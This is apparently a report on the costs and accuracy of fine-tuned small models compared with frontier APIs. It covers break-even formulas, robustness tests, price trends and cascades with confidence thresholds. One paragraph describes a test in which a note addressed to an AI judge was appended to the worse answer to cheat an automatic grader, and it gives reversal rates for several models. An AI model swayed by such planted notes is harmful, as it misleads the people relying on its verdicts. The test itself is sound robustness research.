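Both Mint models are on the cost-accuracy frontier for both versions. Mint-Ag, the larger one, leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.7 points on version 2, a difference of one task out of 27. It leads by 10 points on version 1.1, but with 50 tasks an unpaired 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. It is safer to say that Mint-Ag is close to a frontier model than that it is better. The smaller Mint model keeps up on version 1.1 but falls 15 points behind on the harder version 2.

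Coming close is still notable, because six other open models built for agent work, most with 30 to 35 billion parameters, scored at most 11% on version 2. The comparison leaves out the Qwen models that Wang and colleagues started from, so it does not show how much their training contributed to the result.

The costs of the Mint models, like those of Occamy-1.0, are estimated from what providers charge for the base models. Mint-Ag's real cost would have to be 4.5 times the estimate to equal GPT-5.6 Sol's, which could happen if traffic is light.

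The software around the model also affects such comparisons. On part of another benchmark, FinSearchComp, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.1% in the software that Wang and colleagues built for financial agents. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 in its own software, scored 80.4%, much closer to Mint-Ag's 89.0%. On FinanceAgentBench, every model ran in the benchmark's official software, so software differences don't affect the comparison in the table.

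### Requests in other languages

A model trained for one job can also fail when its inputs change. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya on Portuguese requests to a voice assistant and tested it on 1,000 requests in 52 language versions. Each request kept the same meaning and the same five possible intents in every version. The December 2026 version of their paper compares the fine-tuned model with the original Laya and with Jev, which they did not train on the task.

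| Language | Original Laya | Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.732 | 0.973 | 0.950 |
| English | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Japanese | 0.802 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Finnish | 0.636 | 0.785 | 0.935 |
| Welsh | 0.420 | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| Amharic | 0.344 | 0.571 | 0.905 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than Jev in only 6 of the 52 versions: Portuguese, English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and mainland Chinese. A company that tested only in Portuguese and English would choose the fine-tuned model over Jev and then get wrong answers to 43% of its Amharic requests.

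This failure came from the original Laya, which was weak in Amharic. Fine-tuning on Portuguese examples raised accuracy in every language and narrowed the Amharic gap to Jev from 56 points to 33, but it could only partly make up for that weakness. Before fine-tuning a small model, a developer should therefore test the original in every language it will have to handle.

Even in Portuguese, the fine-tuned model's lead over Jev depends on the test resembling the training data. When Brom and Weigang gave the fine-tuned model the five options without the request, it still chose correctly 42% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, because it had learned which intents were common in the training data. When they made the wrong options more similar to the right one, it beat Jev only on items that it could also answer without the request. The fine-tuned model could lose its lead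 if people began to ask for different things.

### Typing errors and missing punctuation

The requests in MASSIVE are unusually clean. Brom and Weigang added typing errors to them, both alone and combined with swapped neighbouring words and missing capitals, punctuation and accents.

| Input | Jev, Portuguese | Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | Jev, English | Fine-tuned Laya, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
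| Clean | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| Mixture, with errors in 10% of words | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.939 |
| Mixture, with errors in 20% of words | 0.934 | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The fine-tuned model loses more accuracy than Jev in every row, and its lead disappears with the mixture. Losing a few points is also enough to disrupt a confidence gate, which accepts an answer only if the model's stated probability is high enough.

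Typing errors can do more damage when someone picks them deliberately. Brom and Weigang searched for the most harmful single error in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and the errors they found changed the fine-tuned model's answer for 27.5% of the requests. In an English example, the model classified "open temperature" as a question about the weather, but "open temprature" as a request to play music. The search needs many calls to the model, and Brom and Weigang did not run it on Jev.

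Training with noise makes a model more accurate on requests that contain ordinary errors. Brom and Weigang repeated the fine-tuning with random errors in half of the training requests. On Portuguese requests with the 10% mixture, accuracy rose from 0.930 to 0.946, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the noise, and accuracy on clean requests did not fall. The method needs no extra labels, so there is little reason not to use it when people will type the inputs.

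Laya also learned an accidental pattern, like the cheque model that always returned the same date. Brom and Weigang trained it to recognise fake news in Portuguese, where it scored 0.981 and Jev scored 0.716. When the punctuation was removed, Laya's score fell by 34 points. The fake articles in this collection contain more quotation marks and exclamation marks than the real ones, and the model had learned to use this difference to identify them. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because its articles have the same punctuation patterns.

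After training on text without punctuation or capitals, Laya scored 0.931 on such text, so the words alone contain most of the necessary information. But its score on ordinary articles fell by about seven points.

### Change over time

Inputs and labels can also change after a company starts using a model. Brom and Weigang simulated this with streams of 9,000 requests in which the inputs or labels changed partway through. Laya answered a request when its confidence was high enough and otherwise passed it to a person, with a target of 95% accuracy on the requests it answered.

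The accuracy of those answers fell by 6.0 points when topics missing from the training data appeared, and by 9.5 points when two pairs of intents swapped labels. Switching from Portuguese to English made almost no difference, as the results by language suggest.

Retraining helped only partly. Brom and Weigang checked accuracy in blocks of 500 requests. Without retraining, accuracy was below the target in 94% of the blocks after the new topics appeared and in 96% of those after the label swap. With three rounds of retraining, the figures were still 83% and 62%. Each round also needs newly labelled examples, which adds to the cost of keeping a small model.

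The speed of real change varies from year to year. Brom and Weigang also used news headlines from 2012 to 2022 to measure how a model's accuracy changed at the start of each new year without retraining. Accuracy fell by between 2.6 and 36.6 points at five of the ten transitions between years, and fell by less than two points or rose at the other five.

A frontier model might adapt faster to a swapped label because a developer can describe the change in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. In the agent tests by Li and colleagues, models read policy changes correctly but acted on them in only 22% to 72% of cases.

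### Were frontier models tested under the same changes?

Brom and Weigang tested only Jev and Laya on other languages and typing errors, and only Laya on the changing streams of text. Their results show that a fine-tuned small model can lose its lead over a general decision model. But neither their tests nor the test on Indian-style cheques by Patel and colleagues shows how a frontier model would have done.

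Subramanian tested frontier models on one kind of unexpected input. The test added a note addressed to the judge at the end of the worse of two answers, as someone might do to cheat an automatic grader. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 23.3% of Jev's and 77.3% of those of the small language model Qwen3.5-4B.

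Five of the 14 decision models resisted the note about as well as the frontier models, and one of them, DReX-Max, never changed a correct verdict. A company whose users write the text being judged can therefore find a cheap model that resists this attack, but it has to test candidates for that resistance. Mercury-Decide changed 49% of its correct verdicts even though it was one of the five most accurate decision models in the study.

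## How much use repays the fixed cost of fine-tuning?

A plot of cost per answer leaves out what a company spends before the first answer. PayPal's small decision model classifies 1,000 programming sessions for six cents of GPU time, but the team first had to obtain 1,818 labels, train the model and test it. If a company spends $F$ on preparation and $m$ on each answer, its average cost after $N$ answers is $F/N + m$. This average falls as the company uses the model, which moves the model's point on the plot to the left, but a company that needs few answers may never get near the published position.

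If an API charges $p$ per answer, the two total costs are equal when $F + mN = pN$. The break-even volume is

$$N^* = \frac{F}{p - m}$$

If $m$ is as large as $p$, fine-tuning never pays for itself.

Brom and Weigang use a simpler version, in which labels are the only fixed cost and local answers are free. With $L$ labels at a price of $c$ each,

$$N^* = \frac{L\,c}{p}$$

This is a lower limit because it omits computing costs and engineers' time. The engineers' time is the more serious omission, since Laya's computing costs are small. Training on 4,000 labels took 17 seconds on one GPU, and ten million answers would take about 33 hours on a CPU.

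### How many labels are enough?

The company can't choose $L$ freely, because the small model has to be accurate enough to replace the API. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya on different numbers of Portuguese voice-assistant requests, three times for each number, and compared it with Jev on the same test items. They set the non-inferiority margin at two points.

At 3,500 labels, the lower end of the 95% interval was −2.1 points, just outside the margin. At 4,000 labels, the two models were equally accurate (interval −1.5 to 1.5), so Laya passed. With all 11,274 labels, Laya was 1.5 points more accurate than Jev (0.1 to 2.9). This lead is smaller than the one in the language comparison because the training recipe was different.

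The number of labels depends heavily on the task. Brom and Weigang repeated the test in four other domains, with 250 to 8,000 labels. The last column below gives the break-even volume, assuming that a label costs $0.05 and that 1,000 Jev decisions cost $0.016, as they did on the voice-assistant requests.

| Task | Labels to be non-inferior to Jev | Labels to be more accurate | Break-even at non-inferiority |
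|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 250 | 250 | 0.8 million |
| Fake news in Portuguese | 250 | 250 | 0.8 million |
| Voice-assistant requests | 4,000 | 11,274 | 12 million |
| Topics of news headlines | 8,000 | Not reached | 25 million |
| Truth ratings of political claims | Not reached | Not reached | None |

On the political claims, neither model did much better than always answering "false", which is right 28.5% of the time. The models received only the claim, which may not contain enough information to predict a fact-checker's rating on a six-level scale, no matter how many labeled examples are used for training.

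Brom and Weigang chose the two-point margin because it is about the smallest difference their test could detect, not because a loss of two points is harmless. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, losing two points of accuracy costs an average of two cents per answer, over a thousand times what Jev charges.

### The same labels against two APIs

The 4,000 labels for the voice-assistant task cost $200 at $0.05 each. The table compares Jev with an API that charges 0.5 cents per answer, close to the 0.67 cents GPT-6 Sol cost in the earlier example with cached instructions.

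| Price of a label | Cost of 4,000 labels | Break-even against Jev | Break-even against an API at $0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $200 | 12 million decisions | 40,000 decisions |
| $0.50 | $2,000 | 124 million decisions | 400,000 decisions |

A company that makes 40,000 decisions a month would recover the $200 in one month if it would otherwise pay half a cent per answer, and in about 26 years if it would otherwise use Jev. A claim that fine-tuning "pays off quickly" is hard to interpret without knowing which API the company would have used. Brom and Weigang conclude that price hardly matters in the choice between Laya and Jev below tens of millions of decisions. The choice then depends on other considerations, such as whether the text may leave the company's machines.

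The 40,000 figure assumes that 4,000 labels, which were enough to match Jev, are also enough to replace the more expensive API. If a frontier model is more accurate than Jev on the task, the fine-tuned model could need more labels to match it, or might not match it with any number of labels.

The formula also leaves out the value of any gain in accuracy from the small model. If the share of answers that are wrong falls by $\Delta a$ and each error costs $e$, the saving per answer rises from $p$ to $p + e\,\Delta a$. All 11,274 labels cost $564, which takes 35 million decisions to recover if the only saving is Jev's fees. If each error costs one dollar, Laya's 1.5-point lead in accuracy reduces that to about 38,000 decisions. Across the 95% interval for that lead, the break-even volume ranges from about 19,000 to 550,000. The calculation also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same.

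### When labels are almost free

A label can cost much less than five cents if a language model writes it. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 2,000 head-scan reports by the age of any bleeding, then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the labelled reports. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled, the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 was 0.845 and GPT-4o's was 0.850 (95% interval for the difference −0.021 to 0.011).

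The GPT-4o labels and one training run cost about $6. Over three years, fine-tuning recovers that cost at about 900 reports a year, or 1,900 if the alternative is GPT-4o at the batch price.

This calculation also makes the GPU almost free, because it spreads the hardware's price over 4,000 hours of use a year at 4,500 reports an hour, or 18 million reports. A hospital with 900 reports would need the GPU for 12 minutes a year. This is fair if the hospital already has a GPU that is busy with other work. If it bought a $2,000 card for this job alone, it would need about 900,000 reports to recover the price.

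The $6 also excludes the work of the radiologists and residents, who read 100 reports for validation and 100 for testing. They read most of these more than once, about 500 readings in all. Even at $0.50 each, the readings would cost $250, about 40 times as much as the training labels. The hospital would bear some of this cost even without fine-tuning, because it would have to test GPT-4o too.

GPT-4o can label training documents cheaply, but the documents still need to be real. When GPT-4o also wrote the training reports, the best resulting model scored 0.645, no better than Gemma's 0.667 without fine-tuning.

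Some organisations already have the labels. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), training a classifier for a database of terrorist attacks cost $5 to $15 in GPU time. Running three API models over all 170,623 records would cost $148, or about $49 per model. At that average price, training pays for itself after roughly 17,000 to 52,000 records. Researchers who change their categories or prompt have to pay for the API to process every record again, while another run of the local classifier costs almost nothing.

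### Adding the hardware

A company that needs a GPU of its own has to recover its price, or its rent, in addition to the cost of the labels. Suppose the company spends $F$ on hardware and preparation and $R$ a month on electricity and other running costs. If it handles $V$ answers a month, the time to break even is

$$t^* = \frac{F}{pV - R}$$

months. Unlike the break-even volume, this time depends on how fast the answers come in. If the API bill $pV$ is no larger than $R$, the company never recovers its money.

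*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long hardware takes to pay for itself for nine open models without fine-tuning. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter model runs on a $2,000 RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, and produces 200 tokens a second, which the study estimates as 126.7 million tokens over a month of eight-hour working days. The same number of tokens from GPT-5, one-third input and two-thirds output, would cost about $897. At that volume, after about $14 a month for electricity, the card pays for itself in 2.3 months.

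This assumes that the company uses every token the GPU can produce in working hours. Patil, who found that one model matched API prices at about two requests per second, criticises the study for this assumption. Its effect is clearest where Pan and colleagues recommend small models such as this one to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, with a break-even time of 0.3 to 3 months. But 10 million tokens is 8% of the card's capacity. That many tokens would cost $71 with GPT-5, so the card would take almost three years to pay for itself. Against Claude 4 Opus, the most expensive API in the study, it would take about four months.

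The study also leaves out the cost of staff, maintenance and the rest of the computer. Its throughput figures may be too low, since a GPU that handles many requests together can produce far more than 200 tokens a second. Higher throughput would shorten the break-even time for a company with enough traffic to use the extra capacity, but it would not help one with 10 million tokens a month.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the daily volume instead of assuming full use. The table gives its break-even times at 30 million tokens a day, or 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

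| GPU | Price | Against GPT-5 nano | Against GPT-5 mini | Against Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | $500 | 73 days | 15 days | 1 day |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $900 | 132 days | 27 days | 2 days |
| RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 292 days | 59 days | 4 days |

At one million tokens a day, the RTX 5090 would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover its price against GPT-5 nano. The abstract's claim that hardware breaks even "in under four months" at 30 million tokens a day is therefore too general. It holds for all three cards against GPT-5 mini, but only for the cheapest card against GPT-5 nano.

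The cheapest card, the RTX 5060 Ti, can probably handle this traffic. Thirty million tokens a day averages about 350 a second, and the card reached 2,114 output tokens a second on short requests with an 8-billion-parameter model. Buying the largest card would quadruple the break-even time and leave most of its capacity idle, although long documents or quick replies might require the larger card.

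The card takes longer to pay for itself on structured tasks than the table suggests. Knoop and Holtmann assume equal amounts of input and output, which gives GPT-5 nano an average price of $0.23 per million tokens, but its input costs $0.05 per million. Using it to classify texts of 1,000 tokens, with one label returned for each, would cost close to $0.05 per million tokens, so the card would take four to five times as long to pay for itself at the same rate of token use.

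In some comparisons, a rented GPU costs more than an API at any volume. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that one GPU's monthly rent would buy 3.7 billion tokens from an API at $0.60 per million, or 14.9 billion at $0.15. One GPU in the study could serve only about 288 million tokens a month. The paper suggests that a company would need more than one GPU to break even, but renting more GPUs raises the cost and the capacity together, so each GPU would have to serve more tokens. That may be possible, because 288 million tokens a month is only about 110 a second, while the H100 in Patil's tests produced about 6,000 a second at full load with an 8-billion-parameter model.

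Sharing GPUs can also change which option is cheaper. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares one developer's $8,785 API bill for coding agents with the cost of renting four B200 GPUs for a total of $16 an hour. Reserving the GPUs around the clock for four weeks would cost $10,752. If the developer paid for only 160 hours and other people used the GPUs the rest of the time, the cost would be $2,560.

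### Six million dollars against $200,000

At very high volume, preparation and idle time matter much less. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's customer-support assistant, in which one fine-tuned model with 235 billion parameters chooses the action and another with 80 billion writes the reply. Both are much larger than the small models in the other comparisons, and only choosing the action is a structured task. The team estimates that serving the assistant costs about $200,000 a year on its own hardware, compared with about $6 million through a proprietary API.

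The $200,000 covers hardware and power at the measured utilization, but not engineers, on-call staff, model development or the shared software platform. Zhao and colleagues write that adding labour would not close the cost gap, which is probably right because the gap is $5.8 million a year. But their claim of a more than tenfold saving would fail if the excluded costs passed $400,000 a year, and a small team of engineers could easily cost more than that.

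Those costs don't shrink with traffic. A company with 1% of Airbnb's volume would have an API bill of about $60,000 a year, which might not pay for one engineer. Airbnb's policy classifier costs as much as an API at 15 to 30 requests a minute if we count only the GPU, so it would need more traffic than that to also cover the pay of the people who built it.

The API estimate depends on the list price of an unnamed model. Zhao and colleagues report roughly ten million turns a year, with up to three calls per turn to the larger model, each using about 8,000 input and 200 output tokens. At the prices in Pan and colleagues' study, three such calls would cost about 40 cents with Claude 4 Opus and 3.6 cents with GPT-5, before any reasoning tokens. Ten million turns would therefore cost about $4 million or $360,000. The turn count is known only to an order of magnitude, but the $6 million seems to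 reflect the price of an expensive model. If a cheaper one had been good enough, switching to it would have achieved most of the saving without any GPUs.

### Retraining and checking

The break-even formula treats preparation as a one-time cost, but a model whose inputs or labels change needs new training data. A company that buys 4,000 new labels at $0.05 each every year has to make about 34,000 decisions a day to break even against Jev, or 110 a day against an API that charges half a cent per decision. With quarterly retraining, both figures are four times as high.

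Finding out whether the model needs retraining also takes labels. In their simulated streams, Brom and Weigang labelled a random 5% of the answers that Laya gave without human review. At $0.05 a label, this adds a quarter of a cent to the average answer:

$$0.05 \times \$0.05 = \$0.0025$$

Compared with the half-cent API, these checks halve the saving and double the break-even volume to 80,000. Compared with Jev, the checks alone cost over 150 times as much as the fee saved, so the company would never break even. A company with millions of answers could check a much smaller share and still notice a large drop in accuracy. An API's answers need some checking too, so the comparison should include only the extra checking that the fine-tuned model needs.

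Retraining only when the checks show a problem might save money. In Brom and Weigang's test on news headlines, this cost less on average than retraining on a fixed schedule across the five yearly transitions where accuracy had fallen, but the 95% interval was consistent with no difference in cost.

### Falling API prices

The savings from fine-tuning depend on future API prices, which may be lower than today's. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted exponential curves to 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to March 2026. In these fits, prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens) and every 1.55 years for models between $0.50 and $5.

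If the price halves every $h$ years, a company with a steady volume and an API bill of $B$ in the first year at today's price would save, over an unlimited time,

$$\int_0^\infty B\,2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{B\,h}{\ln 2}$$

For economy models, this comes to 1.6 times today's annual bill. A company that spends more than that on preparation never recovers it, even if running the local model costs nothing. The table shows how falling prices lengthen the break-even time.

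| Break-even time at constant prices | If prices halve every 1.55 years | If prices halve every 1.10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 years | 5.0 years | Never |

Falling API prices hardly affect a project that would pay for itself in six months, but they can make one that would take two years unprofitable. The payback time for an RTX 5090 against GPT-5 nano would rise from 292 days to about 400. At lower traffic, where payback would take 24 years at constant prices, the card would never pay for itself.

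Du's curves fit the data loosely. Time explains only 19% of the variation in log prices for economy models, 31% for mid-tier models and 3% for flagship models, which cost more than $5. Flagship prices therefore show no clear decline to project. OpenAI's recent prices have risen, with GPT-6 Astra costing $10 per million input tokens, up from $5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

But a company can switch from the flagship to a cheaper model. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 at a fifth of the price ($1 instead of $5 for input and $6 instead of $30 for output). Luna scored higher on 9 of the 23 benchmarks with results for both models and lower on the other 14. It was much worse at recalling details from long inputs (41.3% against 81.5%), which would matter for work such as contract extraction.

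Suppose a company fine-tuned a model when GPT-5.5 came out and expected to recover the cost in a year. By the time Luna appeared, it would have recovered about a fifth. If Luna turned out to be accurate enough for the task, recovering the rest would take almost four more years at Luna's price. The company should still keep using the fine-tuned model as long as running and maintaining it costs less than using Luna, because switching would not bring back the money already spent.

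## How should one choose between the models, or combine them?

Even when a company knows the cost and accuracy of every candidate model, a cost-accuracy frontier usually leaves several to choose from. The company can rank them by a single number that combines cost and accuracy, or use two together, sending easy requests to the small model and hard ones to the larger model.

### Cost per correct answer

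Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, rank models by the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer. Suppose an attempt at problem $p$ with model $m$ costs $C_m(p)$ and succeeds with probability $R_m(p)$. If attempts are independent, the first success takes $1/R_m(p)$ attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is

$$v(m,p) = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

The expected cost of a correct answer is infinite for a problem that the model never solves, so the study adds a human expert as a fallback and uses the expert's fee whenever that is lower. With models from 2024 and early 2025, a problem from the AIME mathematics competition cost $2.03 on average with o3-mini and the expert, and $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B and the expert. On two-digit addition, Llama 3.1 8B was about 400 times cheaper than the reasoning model o1.

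This measure, like the cost per success in the comparison of office tasks, suits work where somebody checks the result and can request another attempt. On a structured task, a program can detect a reply in the wrong format, but it can't determine from the label "billing" alone that a ticket belongs to another team.

Cost-of-pass also hardly distinguishes between accuracies near 100%. The invented models A, B and C from the earlier example label text with 94%, 94.5% and 96% accuracy, at 0.01, 0.4 and 1 cent per answer. Their costs per correct answer are 0.011, 0.42 and 1.04 cents. C costs 98 times as much as A per correct answer, close to the 100-fold difference in their prices, even though C makes a third fewer errors. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing does better than every model by this measure, because it is free and right half the time.

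Cost-of-pass also assumes that retrying helps, but a fine-tuned classifier normally returns the same label each time it gets the same text, so a second attempt repeats the error. Zellinger and Thomson make a similar criticism, that a model with 50% average accuracy may solve half of the problems every time and the other half never. Erol and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating the success rate separately for each problem, but dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average accuracy does not avoid it.

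### Adding the price of error

Zellinger and Thomson put errors and fees in the same unit. Their price of error, $\lambda$, is the smallest payment that would make up for one wrong answer. If a model costs $c$ per answer and is wrong on a share $e$ of answers, the expected cost of an answer is

$$L = c + \lambda e$$

For the three invented models, in cents per answer:

| Price of error | A | B | C | Cheapest |
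|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.40 | A |
| $0.50 | 3.01 | 3.15 | 3.00 | C, barely |
| $1 | 6.01 | 5.90 | 5.00 | C |
| $10 | 60.01 | 55.40 | 41.00 | C |

A and C cost the same when $0.0001 + 0.06\lambda = 0.01 + 0.04\lambda$, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.01 - 0.0001}{0.06 - 0.04} = \$0.495$$

A is the best choice if each error costs less than about 50 cents, and C is the best choice if it costs more. B is never the best choice, based on the cost per avoided error calculated earlier.

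Real models can be compared in the same way. In the word-sense test by Philippov and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% for about 1.07 cents an item, and the specialist with 298 million parameters scored 90.5% for almost nothing. GPT-5.5 is worth its fee if a wrong answer costs more than about 21 cents (1.07 divided by 0.051, the difference in accuracy). The specialist's $c$ should also include its fixed cost divided by the number of answers, which lowers the threshold.

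When one kind of error is worse than the other, each needs its own cost. A company that screens content can multiply the cost of a wrongly blocked post by the share of posts wrongly blocked, do the same for missed violations, and add the two results.

The price itself can be hard to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for a medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. They assume an average payout of $500,000, one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, a real error behind two-thirds of suits, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. The price is then

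$$\$500{,}000 \times \frac{2/3 \times 1/100{,}000}{1/100} \approx \$333$$

This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true cost of an error is probably higher. A misrouted support ticket may take up a few minutes of an employee's time. A company that is unsure what its errors cost can calculate the threshold first and then judge only whether they cost more or less than that.

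### How far the results on mathematics carry over

Zellinger and Thomson applied the method to 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They compared three reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B) with three that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1 and two Llama models). The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

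The paper puts the cost per error above which reasoning is worthwhile at $0.01 in its abstract and conclusion, but at $0.20 in its results section. Both figures are low, since an error that takes five minutes to fix costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. The threshold is much higher when delays are also costly. If each minute of delay costs $10, reasoning is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $10 according to the introduction, or $100 according to the results section.

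The formula also applies to structured tasks, but with different thresholds, because a threshold is the extra fee divided by the reduction in the error rate, and that reduction is large on hard mathematics. At Airbnb, extra reasoning did not meaningfully improve accuracy, so paying for it would not be worthwhile at any plausible price of error.

Zellinger and Thomson also advise companies to use the most powerful model available when they automate meaningful human work, because errors usually cost far more than inference. This advice depends on the most powerful model also being the most accurate. When a fine-tuned small model is both cheaper and more accurate, as seems likely for relation extraction with steady traffic, the high cost of errors is a reason to choose the small model. Where the frontier model is a few points more accurate, the advice holds unless errors cost very little.

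### How a cascade works

In a cascade, the small model answers every request first and returns a probability for its answer. A program accepts the answer if the probability reaches a threshold. Otherwise it passes the request to the larger model, whose answer is final. The company pays for the small model every time and for the larger one only on the share $s$ of requests that the program escalates:

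$$c_{\text{cascade}} = c_{\text{small}} + s\,c_{\text{large}}$$

Here $c_{\text{large}}$ should be the average cost of the escalated requests, which may be longer than the rest. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, write the accuracy as

$$a_{\text{cascade}} = a_{\text{small}} + s\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the larger model's lead on the escalated requests alone. The cascade can be more accurate than the larger model only if the small model is the better of the two on the requests it keeps.

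Suppose A escalates the fifth of its requests with the lowest probabilities to C. In a million requests, the errors might fall like this:

| | 800,000 requests A keeps | 200,000 requests A escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if A answers | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Errors if C answers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Errors of the cascade | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The cascade is as accurate as C, at 96%, and costs $2,100 instead of $10,000. The saving depends on A's probabilities being lower where A is wrong. If the probabilities were unrelated to A's errors, the escalated fifth would be a random sample and the cascade would make 56,000 errors, no better than random mixing.

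A small change in the table also changes the choice. Suppose C makes only 15,000 errors on the requests A keeps, and 25,000 on the others. The cascade then makes 45,000 errors, compared with 40,000 for C alone. The cascade still saves $7,900, but C alone is better if each error costs more than $1.58.

### Choosing the threshold

If the small model's probabilities are calibrated, the price of error determines the threshold. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ costs $(1-p)\lambda$ in expected errors. Escalating it costs $c_{\text{large}} + e_{\text{large}}\lambda$, where $e_{\text{large}}$ is the larger model's error rate on such requests. The program should therefore accept the answer when

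$$p \ge 1 - e_{\text{large}} - \frac{c_{\text{large}}}{\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.88 if C's fee is one cent, its error rate on the hard requests is 10%, and each error costs 50 cents.

Brom and Weigang use the version in which requests go to a person who makes no mistakes. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. They tested this on the Portuguese voice-assistant requests, measuring cost in reviews. With that threshold, Jev cost 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 with a threshold fitted to labelled data. The original Laya cost 0.99, almost as much as sending every request to a person, because its probabilities were too high. Rescaling them lowered its cost to 0.79.

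Many companies would rather set an accuracy target, such as requiring 95% of the answers a program accepts on its own to be correct. The obvious method is to collect labelled requests, try thresholds from the lowest upwards, and keep the first one at which 95% of the accepted answers are correct. Brom and Weigang tested this method in 190 evaluations covering different models, languages, tasks and targets. In each, they drew thousands of random calibration samples from a pool of labelled items, chose a threshold on each sample, and checked it on the whole pool. They counted the method as failing if the accepted answers clearly fell short of the target in more than 5% of the draws, and it failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations.

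The cause is sampling error. The method stops at the first threshold where the measured accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy there is close to the target and about as likely to be below it as above. Where the target was hard enough to matter, thresholds chosen this way missed it in 39% to 53% of the draws in the main tests. A larger sample reduces the size of the shortfall but doesn't make it much less frequent.

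Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, requires evidence that the true accuracy is high enough. It starts from the highest threshold and works down. At each one, it calculates how likely the observed number of correct answers, or a higher number, would be if the true accuracy were exactly at the target $\alpha$:

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \ge k\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of accepted answers and $k$ the number that are correct. If this probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 500 accepted answers and a target of 95%, the obvious method is satisfied with 475 correct answers, whereas Learn then Test needs 484. It kept the promise in all 190 evaluations.

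The price of that certainty is that the program answers fewer requests on its own. The table shows some results with 1,000 calibration labels.

| Model and target | Answered alone, obvious method | Draws below target | Answered alone, Learn then Test | Draws below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese, 95% | 99.3% | 42% | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Original Laya, English, 95% | 83.1% | 50% | 47.1% | 2.3% |
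| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese, 99% | 95.3% | 41% | 85.1% | 1.9% |
| Jev, Portuguese, 99% | 84.8% | 39% | 33.8% | 1.4% |

Jev loses so much at 99% because its API rounds probabilities to two decimals. In one set of 1,000 requests, 728 answers had a probability of 1.00, and four of them were wrong. No threshold can separate those four from the rest, and Learn then Test allows at most two errors in a group of that size. In many draws, no threshold passes, so every request goes to a person.

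A strict accuracy target also requires many labels. Even if the small model makes no errors, Learn then Test needs at least 59 accepted answers to confirm 95% accuracy and 299 to confirm 99%. Rafe and Das tested Jev on a harder task, choosing one of 150 intents. Jev answered 93% of requests alone with an ordinary threshold for 95% accuracy, but only 53% with a stricter form of Learn then Test. Fewer than 1% of the answers under the stricter method were wrong, so the guarantee reduced coverage far more than the target required.

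Brom and Weigang also tried a slightly more permissive Bayesian rule. It accepted more answers than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and never accepted fewer, but it has no guarantee and clearly failed to meet the promised level once.

The guarantee of Learn then Test holds only if new requests resemble the calibration sample, and typing errors or another language are enough to break it. Even on 2,989 new requests from the same collection, the fine-tuned Laya was one point less accurate than before, and its 99% guarantee failed in 30% of the draws.

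### Do cascades beat a single large model?

Rafe and Das measured dozens of cascades that start with a decision model, six of which are shown in the table. The first four rows come from the task with 150 intents, and the last two from a synthetic test of business decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice.

| First model, second model | Accuracy of second model alone | Accuracy of cascade | Share escalated | Cost relative to second model alone |
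|---|---|---|---|---|
| this-that-model-1.0, Gemma 4 31B | 94.2% | 94.2% | 30% | 0.37 |
| decider-2b, Gemma 4 31B | 94.2% | 94.0% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Nimble-9B, Gemma 4 31B | 94.2% | 94.2% | 43% | 1.20 |
| Kev-9B, Jev | 91.3% | 91.0% | 56% | 1.08 |
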